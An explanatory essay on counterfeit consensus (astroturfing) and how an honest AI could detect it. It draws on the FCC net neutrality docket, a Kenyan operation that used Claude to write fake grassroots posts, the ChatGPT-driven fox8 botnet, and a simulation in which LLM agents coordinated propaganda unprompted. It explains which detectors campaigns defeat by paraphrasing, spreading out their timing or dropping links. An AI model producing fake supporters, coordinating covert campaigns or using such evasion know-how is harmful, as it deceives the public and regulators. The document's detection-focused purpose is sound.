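# Honest AI as a defender against counterfeit consensus

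## What is counterfeit consensus, and why can an honest AI not simply answer in kind?

Counterfeit consensus is a false appearance that many separate people independently hold a view or support a cause. Its most familiar form is astroturfing, an organised campaign that hides its sponsor and poses as spontaneous public support. The name comes from AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass, and plays on the word "grassroots". Companies, governments and political groups ran such campaigns with paid staff and simple software long before language models existed. Language models make the work easier because one operator can now produce thousands of messages that sound like different people. The same technology might also help defend against these campaigns. An honest AI is an AI system that does not lie, impersonate people or create false impressions, even when that would help its side. It therefore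 cannot respond by inventing supporters of its own, but it may be able to detect the fake supporters that others have invented.

### The 2017 net neutrality docket

One of the largest documented cases predates modern chatbots. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecommunications regulator, proposed to repeal its own rules on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. US agencies must consider public comments when they write rules, and this proposal drew more than 22 million. The New York Attorney General's office reported in May 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. According to *New York Attorney General* (Arbel, 2021), an Associated Press account of that investigation, a campaign funded by the broadband industry produced more than 8.5 million fake comments in favour of repeal, and a 19-year-old in California submitted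 more than 7.7 million in favour of keeping the rules. Another 1.6 million fake comments also supported the rules, many with mailing addresses outside the United States, and investigators never found their origin.

The industry campaign is the best understood. Broadband for America, a group whose website lists AT&T and Comcast among its members, spent $4.2 million on it, or about 50 cents per fake comment. According to internal documents, the purpose was to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), the group hired six lead generators. These are marketing firms that collect consumers' details in exchange for small rewards. Under the plan Law & Crime described, someone signing up for a discounted children's film would see an invitation to oppose net neutrality,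 and the firm would turn each acceptance into a comment.

Nearly all the firms copied names and addresses from files they already held and told their client that those people had agreed, without asking them. One firm used records from a data breach that somebody had posted online. One comment urging repeal bore the name of a Nassau County man who had been dead for seven years. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that two of the firms, LCX and Lead ID, each independently made up responses for 1.5 million people, and firms from the same campaign had produced more than a million fake comments for other federal proceedings. Fabrication seems to be normal practice in that part of the industry.

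Anyone could download the public docket, and outsiders noticed the fraud quickly. Reporters and researchers had spotted impersonated commenters by about May 2017, when the New York investigation began, according to Boston 25 News. *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality* (Hitlin, Olmstead and Toor, 2017), a Pew Research Center analysis, found that only 6% of the comments were unique and that on more than 100 occasions at least 25,000 comments had reached the FCC within the same second. For HackerNoon's *More than a million pro-repeal net neutrality comments were likely faked* (2017), the data scientist Jeff Kao removed exact duplicates, converted each remaining comment into numbers representing its meaning, and grouped comments whose numbers were close together. One group held 1.3 million comments. Almost no two were identical, so a search for repeated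 text would have missed them, but all shared one sentence structure into which a program had inserted different synonyms.

Finding out who was responsible took far longer. In November 2017 the state's Attorney General, Eric Schneiderman, complained in an open letter that the FCC had refused multiple requests for crucial evidence, as Gizmodo reported. The FCC voted for repeal the next month. The public report appeared four years after the investigation began, along with settlements in which three of the lead generators, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, agreed to pay $4.4 million. Three more firms (LCX, Lead ID and an intermediary, Ifficient) agreed to pay $615,000 in May 2023. Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023) derided that sum. The total of about $5 million is close to what the campaign had cost, and the contractors had to pay it. Investigators found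 no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud, and so no breach of New York law, but they criticised the organisers for ignoring warning signs and concealing the industry's role.

### Three kinds of counterfeit

Here, "fabricator" means any person, organisation or AI that produces counterfeit consensus. A fabricator can fake a crowd in three ways, which leave different traces.

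One way to counterfeit consensus is to invent people. Computer scientists call each invented person a Sybil, one of many fake identities that a single party controls and presents as separate individuals. The Standard's *How Claude AI was misused to amplify praise for CS Wandayi* relays a recent example from Kenya, uncovered by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. An operator there had Claude write posts praising the energy minister in batches of exactly 50, with instructions to make them read like spontaneous grassroots comment. Anthropic found that the posts circulated among fake accounts and local influencers on one platform and influenced no real people. The case also shows why the definition of an honest AI has to cover false impressions in third parties. Claude told its user nothing untrue, but the posts were used to deceive others. A system that writes posts for fifty fake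 citizens on request fails the definition, however candid it is with the person asking.

A fabricator can instead use real people's names without their consent, as the lead generators did. The method is still in use. In spring 2026 the US Department of Labor took comments on a rule to make it easier to include private equity and cryptocurrency in 401(k) plans, a common type of workplace retirement account. The Paypers' *401(k) rule comments draw congressional probe call* reports that the department received about 47,000 comments, and that close to 12,000 of them, all supportive, showed signs of fabrication. These followed five templates and arrived within a single week, while the roughly 30,000 opposing comments varied in wording and arrived over nine weeks. Bloomberg reporters tried to contact some of the supposed supporters and found that some had written nothing and others were dead, according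 to The New Republic's *Top Trump Priority Sees Wave of Support. There's Just One Catch*. Staff at Southern California's air-quality regulator had tried the same check on another wave of comments. The department replied that it weighs the substance of comments rather than their source or number. Members of Congress asked the FBI to investigate. Money Talks News' *Trump's Labor Department Is Opening Your 401(k) to Private Equity* (2026) notes that the final rule went to the White House for review on 5 November.

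Real people also send opinions that somebody else supplied. This is the hardest kind to judge because most of it is ordinary politics. Charities, unions and trade associations have long given their members letters to sign. *Public Comments in the World of Massively Multiplayer Regulatory Proceedings* (2020), a study of the FCC docket, treats made-up names and misused identities as always fraudulent. But it accepts that even a letter with mix-and-match wording need not be fraudulent if a real person picked the words and signed truthfully.

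That line settles cases of fraud but leaves others unresolved. A petition that openly carries one text and its sponsor's name misleads nobody, since any reader can see that the signatories did not write it separately. It becomes counterfeit when software varies the wording to hide the common source, or when the sponsor stays hidden, because readers then mistake an organised response for many separate ones.

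AI writing tools make it even less certain that a letter with a real person's name on it expresses that person's opinion. In August 2026 an archival producer visited the website of Neighbors for Strong Communities, a group campaigning for Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery, and typed a 14-word message thanking California's Attorney General for trying to block the merger. The site's AI returned a letter in the producer's name that urged the Attorney General to drop the case and described a period of unemployment the producer had never mentioned, according to the producer's account in The Contrarian, *I Typed 'Block the Merger.' AI Revised it to 'Drop Your Opposition.'* The producer could still have declined to send it. A spokesperson for the group later conceded that this "should not have happened" and said that thousands of real Californians had taken part; the survey behind the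 tool has since closed, according to a follow-up in The Contrarian, *Before Astroturfing for Paramount, Did This Firm Flack for Flock?* Both pieces come from one opponent of the merger and describe one test, so they cannot show how many other letters the tool distorted.

### Why independence matters

People treat agreement as evidence because separate judges are unlikely to make the same mistake by accident. Suppose an official thinks a proposal is equally likely to be good or bad, and each person who examines it independently is 1.5 times as likely to endorse it if it is good than if it is bad. Each independent endorsement then multiplies the odds that the proposal is good by 1.5, so ten of them raise the odds from even to about 58 to 1. If nine of the ten people simply copied the first, their endorsements add no evidence, and the odds are only 1.5 to 1.

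Most real cases lie somewhere between those extremes, and statisticians have a standard way to place them. Take *n* voices whose opinions have an average pairwise correlation *r*, where 0 means that they vary independently and 1 that they move as one. The average of *n* correlated opinions is noisier than the average of *n* independent ones by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. Dividing by that factor gives the number of independent voices that would carry the same information:

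effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For 10,000 voices with *r* = 0.1, the denominator is 1 + 9,999 × 0.1 = 1,000.9, and the effective number is about 10.

| Average correlation *r* | 10,000 voices count for | 1,000,000 voices count for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 909 | 999 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The effective number of independent voices never rises above 1/*r*, however large the crowd. Another million fabricated voices therefore add almost nothing for a reader who knows they are correlated, but a great deal for the many readers who only count them. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in *Science*, note that the "wisdom of crowds" depends critically on independent judgments, and that people tend to update their opinions based more on what their peers seem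 to think than on evidence.

The formula measures how much we can learn from a crowd about something else, such as whether a rule is wise or what the wider public thinks, but not how many people are in the crowd. A million union members who all trust one leader's advice are still a million people with a claim to be heard, and an election would count every one of them. Invented and impersonated supporters make the headcount wrong, while supplied opinions distort what a reader can infer from an accurate headcount.

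Nobody can measure *r* from a single docket, either. Ten thousand people may agree because they used a common script or because they all noticed the same fact. News also correlates genuine opinions. In 2017 the television host John Oliver urged viewers to defend net neutrality, so the comments they then sent had a common cause. The most frequent text in the whole docket, with 2.8 million copies, came from a form on a campaign website, battleforthenet.com. The largest same-second burst that Hitlin and colleagues found, 475,482 comments, consisted mostly of variations on that site's text. A campaign that gathered real signatures and delivered them in one batch would produce the same pattern. Correlation is a reason to discount the numbers and look closer, but it does not prove that anyone is fake.

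Discounting bulk submissions can still change the picture a great deal. Fewer than 800,000 of the 22 million comments fell outside every duplicate set and cluster that Kao identified. In a random sample of 1,000 of these, only three clearly favoured repeal, whereas about 8.6 million comments in the whole docket did. Stanford CIS's *#NetNeutrality* describes a later study that broke down the same 800,000 comments by state and district. The random sample suggests that the contest looked close almost entirely because of bulk submissions. It does not measure American opinion, since people who write their own letter to a regulator care unusually strongly, and people who signed a form may have been just as sincere.

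### Why not fight fakes with fakes?

If one side floods a docket, the other could flood it back. Whether that works is part of a more general question that the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised in 2019 as the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from game theory, where the second player in some symmetric games cannot have a winning strategy because the first player could adopt it and win too. Christiano applied the idea to competition between humans and AI systems whose goals conflict with theirs. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has a comparable strategy that would gain them about as much. If it holds, good intentions are no competitive disadvantage. Humans who start with 99% of the resources should end up with roughly 99% of the influence, since they could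 split into 99 groups, each of which does as well as the AI.

Christiano offered this as a premise to test and listed ways it might fail. Two of them bear on counterfeit consensus. Manipulating people may be easier than informing them or protecting them from manipulation, and a rival without scruples can use methods that others refuse to use. Fabricated support relies on both. An honest AI has the technical ability to generate a million fictitious citizens, but it would stop being honest if it did so.

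The closest honest substitute for counterfeit consensus is to mobilise people who really agree. Schroeder and colleagues accept that AI tools, if openly disclosed and free of impersonation, might help people take part who are now kept out by language or lack of time. But honest mobilisation is limited by the number of people who agree and can spare ten minutes, whereas fabrication has no such limit.

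Their article also gives the fullest account of what the honest side now faces. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep persistent identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to how people respond, need little human supervision, and can operate across platforms. Older botnets repeated themselves on rigid schedules, and detectors caught them by looking for accounts that behaved too much alike. Swarm agents can post at irregular hours, in local slang, with photorealistic faces. They can map a social network, settle into the communities most open to them and stay for months. They may also run very large numbers of small experiments on wording and spread whichever version works. A swarm could seed the same story in groups that otherwise have nothing in common, making it seem that people from opposite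 camps had independently reached the same conclusion. A sensible reader would find that kind of agreement persuasive. Some of this is forecast, and the article separates documented trends from projections. The Kenyan operation, with its batches of fifty, falls well short of such a swarm.

Schroeder and colleagues give two reasons why benign swarms cannot cancel out malicious ones. Social platforms tend to reward content that provokes outrage, fear and group loyalty, so manipulative material travels further than civil or nuanced material. Benign actors also have ethical constraints against deception, impersonation and the exploitation of emotional biases, the tactics that make malicious swarms effective. These are specific cases of Christiano's two failures. Schroeder and colleagues do allow for defensive agents that spread accurate information, provided that every message is clearly labeled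 and independent bodies oversee the whole effort. But they warn that even these agents could bury human voices under synthetic text, the outcome they are meant to prevent, if they post indiscriminately.

Answering in kind would also be a mistake for a defender with no scruples. The 2017 docket contained roughly 9.3 million fake comments for net neutrality and 8.5 million against. Nobody has shown that either set was a reply to the other, but retaliation would have produced the same result. Hardly anyone could tell from the record what the public thought, even though the two sets were similar in size. In November 2017, Kao was already complaining that the FCC's majority was using the irregularities as grounds to disregard public opinion. A side with many real supporters loses more from an unreadable docket than a side with few, because it loses its best evidence of that support.

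Christiano ends by raising another possibility, that a majority that cannot or will not copy a minority's strategy may still be able to stop the minority from using it. Societies handle forged banknotes this way. They make notes hard to forge and prosecute forgers, rather than forging other people's money in return. An honest AI can likewise serve as a defender, working with the people and institutions that run it to detect and expose counterfeit consensus. In this role its honesty does not put it at a disadvantage. Any advantage it has comes from the fabricator's need for concealment. Schroeder and colleagues also aim their detection measures at how messages originate and spread, so nobody has to judge whether the messages are true.

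The defender has three tasks, and people attempted a rough version of each in 2017. It can audit coordination by looking for accounts or people that appear independent but act on a common plan, legitimate or not. Kao did this by clustering the comments. It can trace provenance, the record of what wrote a message, which account sent it, and who organised and paid for it. The New York investigators needed four years and the industry's internal documents to do that. It can also certify support by establishing that supporters are real, distinct people who hold the view attributed to them. The FCC's system was supposed to do a small part of this by validating commenters' email addresses, but Hitlin and colleagues could confirm that it had done so for only 3% of the comments.

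## Can an AI tell organised agreement from independent agreement?

An AI can often tell that a group of accounts is not acting independently, but it has much more trouble telling why. Jeff Kao could find fake net neutrality comments by comparing their texts because the comments shared a template, but a language model can write a different text for every fake supporter. Defenders have therefore moved from comparing messages towards comparing accounts. They look for groups of accounts that behave more alike than separate people normally would, even though each account may look ordinary on its own.

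### Building a coordination network

The standard method is older than ChatGPT. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) sets it out in general form and tests it on five collections of Twitter data. The method works without examples of known fakes to learn from, but investigators have to guess what the accounts behind a campaign would have in common.

The analyst turns that guess into a trace, which is a recorded behaviour that accounts can have in common. For example, a fabricator promoting a website would leave shared links. Other traces include the posts an account re-shares, when it posts, its images, its hashtags and the names it has used. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) mentions others, such as replying to the same post, and describes a search for accounts that re-shared a post within ten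 seconds of it appearing. The analyst also removes accounts with very little activity at this stage, because two accounts that each posted a single link could easily match by accident.

Each remaining account becomes a long row of numbers. If the trace is links, the row has one place for every link that anybody posted, with a 1 where this account posted it and a 0 elsewhere. The analyst then compares rows, often with a measure called cosine similarity, which here runs from 0 for accounts with nothing in common to 1 for accounts with identical rows. For rows of ones and zeros the formula is:

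similarity = links both posted / √(links A posted × links B posted)

Two accounts with ten links each score 8/√(10 × 10) = 0.8 if they have eight links in common, and 0.1 if they have one.

Thousands of strangers share the day's biggest news story, so a rare link should count for more than a popular one. The usual method is TF-IDF weighting, which multiplies the number of times an account used a trace by the logarithm of the trace's rarity. Suppose one account in ten posted a popular link and one in 100,000 posted an obscure one. With base-10 logarithms, the popular link has a weight of 1 and the obscure link a weight of 5. Now take the pair that shared one link out of ten. If that link is obscure and all their others are popular, their similarity rises from 0.1 to 25/(25 + 9), or about 0.74. If the shared link is popular and the others are obscure, their similarity falls to 1/(1 + 225),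 or about 0.004.

The analyst then links each pair of accounts, weights each link by how similar the two accounts are, and deletes all but the strongest links. Accounts that remain connected, directly or through others, form a cluster. In a study of images about the Hong Kong protests, Pacheco and colleagues kept the top 1% of links and found 315 of 2,945 accounts in three suspicious clusters. One supported the protests and two opposed them. For posts about the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation in the Syrian civil war, they kept the top 0.5% and again found clusters on both sides.

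Pacheco and colleagues also ran a bot detector on three of their five collections. In two of these, most of the coordinated accounts looked human, so a search for bots alone would have missed them. They recommend that a person read every cluster, because the network doesn't show whether the accounts are genuine or what their operators intend.

### What the comparison with chance assumes

The approach assumes that authentic users are somewhat independent of each other, so a surprising lack of independence suggests coordination. But keeping the top 0.5% of ties doesn't involve calculating how likely they are to arise by chance. Every dataset has a top 0.5%, even if all the people in it are strangers. The cutoff determines how many ties the analyst examines, and the analyst still has to show that those ties are evidence of coordination.

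Pacheco and colleagues left a formal test for later work. It would repeatedly shuffle the record of who posted what and count how often two accounts came out as similar as the real pair. A careful version would hold fixed how active each account was and how popular each link was. Even then, the shuffled records would represent people who pick links without regard to their interests, their friends or the news. Two members of the same birdwatching club would look far more similar than those records predict. Passing the test therefore shows that two accounts have something in common, but not whether it is a paymaster or a shared hobby.

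Chance is harder to rule out when there are many accounts to compare. Comparing every pair among *n* accounts takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, or about 500 billion for a million accounts. A coincidence with odds of one in a million for any given pair would turn up around 500,000 times.

Few analysts make all those comparisons. Software can list the accounts that posted each link and compare only accounts that appear on the same list. A rare link that 50 accounts posted produces 1,225 pairs. The analyst can ignore links so popular that they carry almost no weight. Time windows narrow the search further. Pacheco and colleagues used 30-minute windows in a study of cryptocurrency promoters that covered 887,239 accounts. Daily windows would have matched too many unconnected people, while much shorter ones would have produced far fewer matches and taken more computing.

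Another shortcut is to compare only the most influential accounts. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) uses data on Britain's 2019 election from 1,179,659 Twitter users, who would form nearly 700 billion pairs. The original analysis compared only the "super-spreaders". Keeping one account in a hundred cuts the number of pairs about ten-thousandfold, but leaves out a campaign made up of many quiet accounts.

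### The fox8 network

*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes the first well-documented network of this kind to use a language model. Its 1,140 Twitter accounts promoted cryptocurrency and three imitation news sites, including fox8.news. The operator appears to have used ChatGPT to write posts and replies. The network came to light because ChatGPT sometimes refused a request and the accounts posted the refusal by mistake.

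Yang and Menczer found 9,112 accounts that had tweeted the phrase "as an ai language model". They checked 100 of these by hand and judged that 76 were probably people sharing ChatGPT's output. They noticed that several of the others kept linking to the same three sites, and then found that 1,140 of the 9,112 accounts did so.

The researchers examined how the accounts behaved together only after that. Each account followed about 13 others in the group, with little variation, whereas follower counts among ordinary users are very uneven. Pairs of accounts in the group were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as pairs in a comparison group that had also posted the phrase. The three websites dated from the same two days in February 2023 and shared an internet address.

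Tools that assess accounts or texts one at a time did badly. Botometer, which scores individual accounts, detected almost none of the bots. A text detector from OpenAI did fairly well on a test set that was half bots, but flagged 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen accounts. Yang and Menczer inspected the 250 highest-scoring accounts and found only a few that looked suspicious.

Leaked refusals first raised suspicion about the bots that text detectors had missed. Shared links then defined the group, and coordination analysis confirmed that the accounts were acting together. Yang and Menczer think the shared links, hashtags and mutual replies could have been enough to identify these bots, though they warn that the same search might not find a different network. Writing in Salon in 2026, Menczer attributed the discovery to sloppy coding that a better operator would avoid.

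### What happens when every message is different

*Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* found remarkably similar patterns in campaigns on several continents and attributes them to the posters' motives. Hired posters do not care about the cause as real activists do, so many put little effort into giving each account its own personality. This is partly why older campaigns were easy to spot, but a language model can give each account a distinct personality with almost no effort.

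Researchers can seldom measure how much this hurts detection, because they do not know which accounts on a real platform are fake. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) avoided this problem by creating the fakes themselves. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels, covering the conflicts in Gaza and Iran between March and August 2025. They then inserted invented campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 channels into copies of this data. Each fake channel imitated the style of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day as cover. In most campaigns, it also published four posts a day promoting a fictional story.

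Five detectors then ranked channels from most to least suspicious. The table shows each detector's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake channel ranks above a randomly chosen real one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

| What the detector compares | Easier campaign | AUC | Harder campaign | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts | 1.00 | Each channel paraphrases | 0.36–0.53 |
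| Posting times | All within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Shared links | Posts carry the same link | 1.00 | No link | Uninformative |
| Overlapping words | Paraphrases with distinctive names | 0.86–0.93 | Only five channels | 0.63 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One vague claim a day | 0.87–0.94 |

A campaign can easily remove identical wording, identical timing and shared links, and the detectors that rely on them then do no better than guessing. Meaning is harder to remove, because the campaign has to keep making its point. The last detector converts messages into numbers that represent their meaning, much as Kao did, using a model that covers several languages. It found campaigns that mixed Russian and English as easily as it found those in one language.

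The high AUC for the quiet campaigns (0.87 to 0.94) is misleading for anyone who has time to check only the top of the list. Among the ten most suspicious channels, an average of one was fake when the campaign paraphrased its claim, and well below one when each channel restated the claim in its own style. The rest were real channels that repeat each other's news.

The real channels wrongly flagged as fake did not come evenly from all sides. When the meaning detector was set to catch 80% of the fake channels in the hardest campaign, it also flagged 16.6% of the real ones. It flagged 30% of "alternative geopolitics" channels and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but none of the eight Israeli channels. The word-overlap detector had a different bias. During the Iran–Israel war of June 2025, it flagged 62.5% of the Israeli channels and 8% of the Palestinian and Arab ones. The groups are small, so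 the exact percentages mean little, but a defender using either tool could accuse one political camp far more often than another.

In a further experiment, a language model wrote the ordinary channels too, and every detector failed. The meaning detector's AUC fell to between 0.57 and 0.61. By its measure, the simulated ordinary channels resembled each other about 40 times as much as real channels do, so the planted campaign no longer stood out. The fake channels also published more cover posts in this experiment, which explains part of the drop. Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn that posts on real platforms may also become more alike as more people write with AI.

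### Shared aims and mutual support

Even if wording and timing no longer reveal a campaign, its purpose still might. Accounts that work for one sponsor have to push the same cause, and they benefit from boosting each other. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi et al., 2025), a study led from the University of Southern California, tested whether AI agents would coordinate like this without being told how. The study simulated a social network of 50 agents. Ten were operators told to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed.

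The operators worked under three conditions. Some knew only the goal, some also knew who their teammates were, and some met periodically to propose tactics, which a separate agent combined into a joint plan.

| | Goal only | Know teammates | Joint plan | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators' re-shares that went to other operators | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Similarity in what two agents re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
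| Similarity in meaning of their own posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |

The operators re-shared each other's posts and copied successful messages without being told to. Learning who their teammates were had nearly as much effect as formal planning. Ballon (2026) reports in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* that the team later repeated the simulation with 500 agents and got consistent results. The researchers advise platforms to look at how accounts behave together, since signs of coordination remain even when each post looks natural.

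The goal-only operators did not know who their teammates were, so they are the closest the experiment came to people who agree without organising. They still directed 82% of their re-shares to each other. On both similarity measures in the table, they differ only slightly from the operators with a joint plan, while the operators as a whole differ greatly from the ordinary agents. Behaviour of this kind separates people who share a cause from people who do not, but it is much weaker at separating organised supporters from unorganised ones, which an auditor of consensus needs to do. The comparison is imperfect, because all ten operators had the same instructions and the same hashtag to promote, and real supporters would vary more.

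Changes over time may be more revealing. Suppose 500 accounts, each with its own wording, spend a week objecting to a bill's cost and then all switch to objecting to its safety within a day, though nothing in the news explains the switch. Independent people would rarely do that. Menczer lists timing, movement through the network and the path of a narrative as patterns that may persist even when agents look different. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds the division of roles between accounts and the way a campaign adapts to feedback. Its simulator can run such campaigns with up to 100,000 agents, but the paper's experiments test the simulator rather than a detector. Following a narrative across accounts requires data that platforms increasingly withhold. Menczer's group lost free access to X data after the fox8 study.

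### Combining weak signals

Since each signal can fail, some researchers combine several. Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, uses a detector to estimate whether each message is AI-written, then looks for concentrations of such messages by user, period and topic. To test the method, Grimme hid "micro-campaigns" of GPT-written messages in real data, and the method recovered clear patterns from them. In data from the 2024 US presidential election, it found growing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity. The planted campaigns are stronger evidence because the right answer was known in advance. A surge of AI-written posts about an election could come from one operator or from thousands of people who each asked a chatbot for help.

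Antonakaki and Ioannidis had tried a different combination in May 2026. *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* covers 353,223 records from six Telegram channels and nine communities on the forum site Reddit, and gives each source a score:

score = ¼ × (similarity + burstiness + shared phrases − variety of vocabulary)

Similarity measures how alike a source's messages are in meaning. Burstiness measures whether the source posts in spurts, and shared phrases are three-word sequences it has in common with other sources. The method rescales each component from 0 to 1 within each news event. IntelSlava, a pro-Russian channel, ranked first in four of six events, with scores between 0.45 and 0.60. Rybar, another pro-Russian channel, ranked last among the Telegram channels in every event, even though its messages were the most alike in most events.

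This is because Rybar writes in Russian, so it shares almost no phrases with English-language channels, and Russian word endings make its vocabulary look more varied. Antonakaki and Ioannidis conclude that no single indicator is enough. The case also shows that a combined score can have the same faults as its parts, since two channels following one plan in different languages could both score low.

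Only one of the score's four components, shared phrases, compares a source with others. The other three describe the source's own output, so a tightly edited publication could score high without coordinating with anybody. On similarity alone, a Reddit forum for defence specialists scored higher than most of the Telegram channels because its members use the same military vocabulary. The study had no list of sources known to be coordinated, so it could show that the rankings were fairly stable but not that they were correct.

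### Language models as investigators

A defender can use a similarity score to group 300 accounts, but somebody still has to find out why they are similar. Human analysts have traditionally done this slow work. A language model can read the full history of every account in a cluster and look for traces that no one specified beforehand. It might find the same invented anecdote in six accounts, a biography that changes from month to month, or an unusual mistake that many of them repeat. It can also look for innocent explanations, such as a news story or charity appeal published an hour before the posts began. An honest AI should look for innocent explanations as hard as it looks for evidence of guilt.

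There is little evidence on how well AI can tell organised agreement from independent agreement. *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse* (Liu, Orten and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearest deployment, a system at a major online video platform. One component finds related accounts, another recognises patterns of synthetic content, and specially adapted language models interpret new spam trends. Over six months the platform removed 50,000 clusters containing 130,000 channels, and the language models halved the number of human reviews.

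These figures show that the system can run at scale, but a count of removals does not show how many were mistakes. The clusters were also small, averaging fewer than three channels each, and they spread spam. A platform can remove spam without deciding whether the people posting it believe it, but a judgement about political support depends on whether people mean what they post. Olejnik and colleagues use language models to judge content in their own simulator and treat the results as measurements rather than as the truth. A defender should likewise treat a model's output about a cluster as a lead that still needs checking.

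### Organising is not faking

Unions, churches, fan groups and petition drives all produce the patterns described above, because they give members a text, a hashtag and a time to post, and ask them to support each other. When Pacheco and colleagues searched for accounts that used identical sequences of hashtags around the 2018 US midterm elections, the largest cluster on one day consisted of 404 users of Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at the president on their behalf after gun deaths. A network analysis of hashtags cannot distinguish those users from 404 puppet accounts.

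Di Marco and colleagues separate coordinated behaviour, which is unusual similarity between accounts, from coordinated *inauthentic* behaviour, which also involves deception such as fake accounts. They describe the accounts in their British election data only as coordinated, because they could not establish from the data whether the accounts were authentic. They add that people also behave similarly without any plan, as when a joke or a hashtag goes viral.

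Swissinfo's 2026 investigation *Manufactured debate* covers 17.5 million comments that European public broadcasters received over 12 months. The largest coordinated community supported Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of Iran's last shah. Its members posted near-identical text hundreds of times, and the same misspelled hashtag appeared on the pages of at least five broadcasters. Most of the broadcasters judged that the majority of accounts belonged to real members of the Iranian diaspora, who had probably received the text through messaging apps, although these patterns usually suggest fake support.

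More than 200 Instagram accounts posted the same German comment calling for harsh punishment of Iranian protesters, and over 190 of the comments arrived within a minute. The accounts were new, had hardly posted before and were almost all connected to each other. Batch delivery of real signatures could explain similar bursts in the FCC docket, but it is much less plausible here because supporters on Instagram normally post from their own accounts.

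Evidence about who controls the accounts is more useful than repetition, since both groups repeated a text. In another of Pacheco and colleagues' studies, six Twitter accounts passed seven usernames between them, including ProTrumpMvmt and AntiTrumpMvmt, apparently to collect money from both camps. Separate people have little reason to trade names like that. Payment is good evidence too. The Austrian broadcaster ORF traced one bot network to an influencer who had bought comments from a Turkish agency, although it never learned who had commissioned the antisemitic posts on its own page.

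Signs that accounts belong to different people also help. Real members of a movement usually had friends and interests before the campaign began. They join late, change the wording, argue with each other and lose interest at different times. The fox8 accounts lacked this variety and had nearly equal numbers of connections. But this evidence is weaker than proof of common control, since a patient fabricator can age accounts and give them hobbies. The lack of such signs can also count against real people who opened an account solely to support a cause.

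A public call to action, such as a template on a union's website, can explain why supporters sound alike, but the absence of one proves little. Activists under a repressive government have good reasons to organise in private, and the Pahlavi supporters' template seems to have circulated that way.

Real and fake support also mix. The German news service Tagesschau found what looked like automated accounts within the pro-Pahlavi activity, posting the same three words minutes apart. A single verdict on the whole cluster would either clear the bots or wrongly accuse real members of the diaspora. A campaign can also persuade outsiders to spread its message. In the TeleTwin simulation, some ordinary channels picked up a planted story and repeated it in their own words, though they were not part of the operation. In each of two runs, the campaign had influenced 11 of the roughly 65 ordinary channels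 that the meaning detector flagged.

An auditor can avoid some of these errors by reporting on accounts rather than movements. Others can check a claim such as "These 190 accounts posted the same sentence within a minute", and it remains true even if thousands of other people sincerely hold the same view. But Olejnik and colleagues also raise the case of real people posting AI-written messages that a central organiser has shaped. Shared links and posting times cannot show whether each of these people agrees with the message.

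## Can a message or campaign be traced to its source?

A message or campaign can often be traced part of the way, but seldom to whoever paid for it. A defender needs only a copy of a message to look for signs of what wrote it. Finding the account that sent it usually takes help from a platform or an AI company, and finding the sponsor usually takes documents that someone wants to keep private. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Nor does knowing whether a machine wrote a comment show whether it is sincere, since a sincere person may use AI and a forger may type by hand.

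### Detecting machine writing

Statistical detectors look for differences between the way people and language models write. Some need no training examples and measure how predictable a text's wording is to a language model, because machine text tends to be more predictable. GECScore, which also needs no training examples, uses a model to correct a text's grammar and measures how much changes, since people usually make more mistakes. Developers train other detectors on labelled examples of human and machine writing.

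Many posts and public comments are too short to give any of these methods much to measure. OpenAI withdrew its own detector because it could not reliably tell AI-written text from human writing. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, tried to build better detectors by training them on harder examples. They took 73,521 real messages from Reddit and Telegram, in 17 languages, and had language models impersonate the people who wrote them. One model summarised each person's interests and opinions from earlier messages. Another then wrote a reply at the same point in the conversation as the person's real reply, and of about the same length.

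They tested the resulting detectors on held-out messages of the same kind and on posts from the fox8 botnet. Each row gives the best AUC in its group. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Type of detector | One message, impersonation data | One message, fox8 | Whole account, impersonation data | Whole account, fox8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Trained on older datasets | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
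| Trained on impersonations | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

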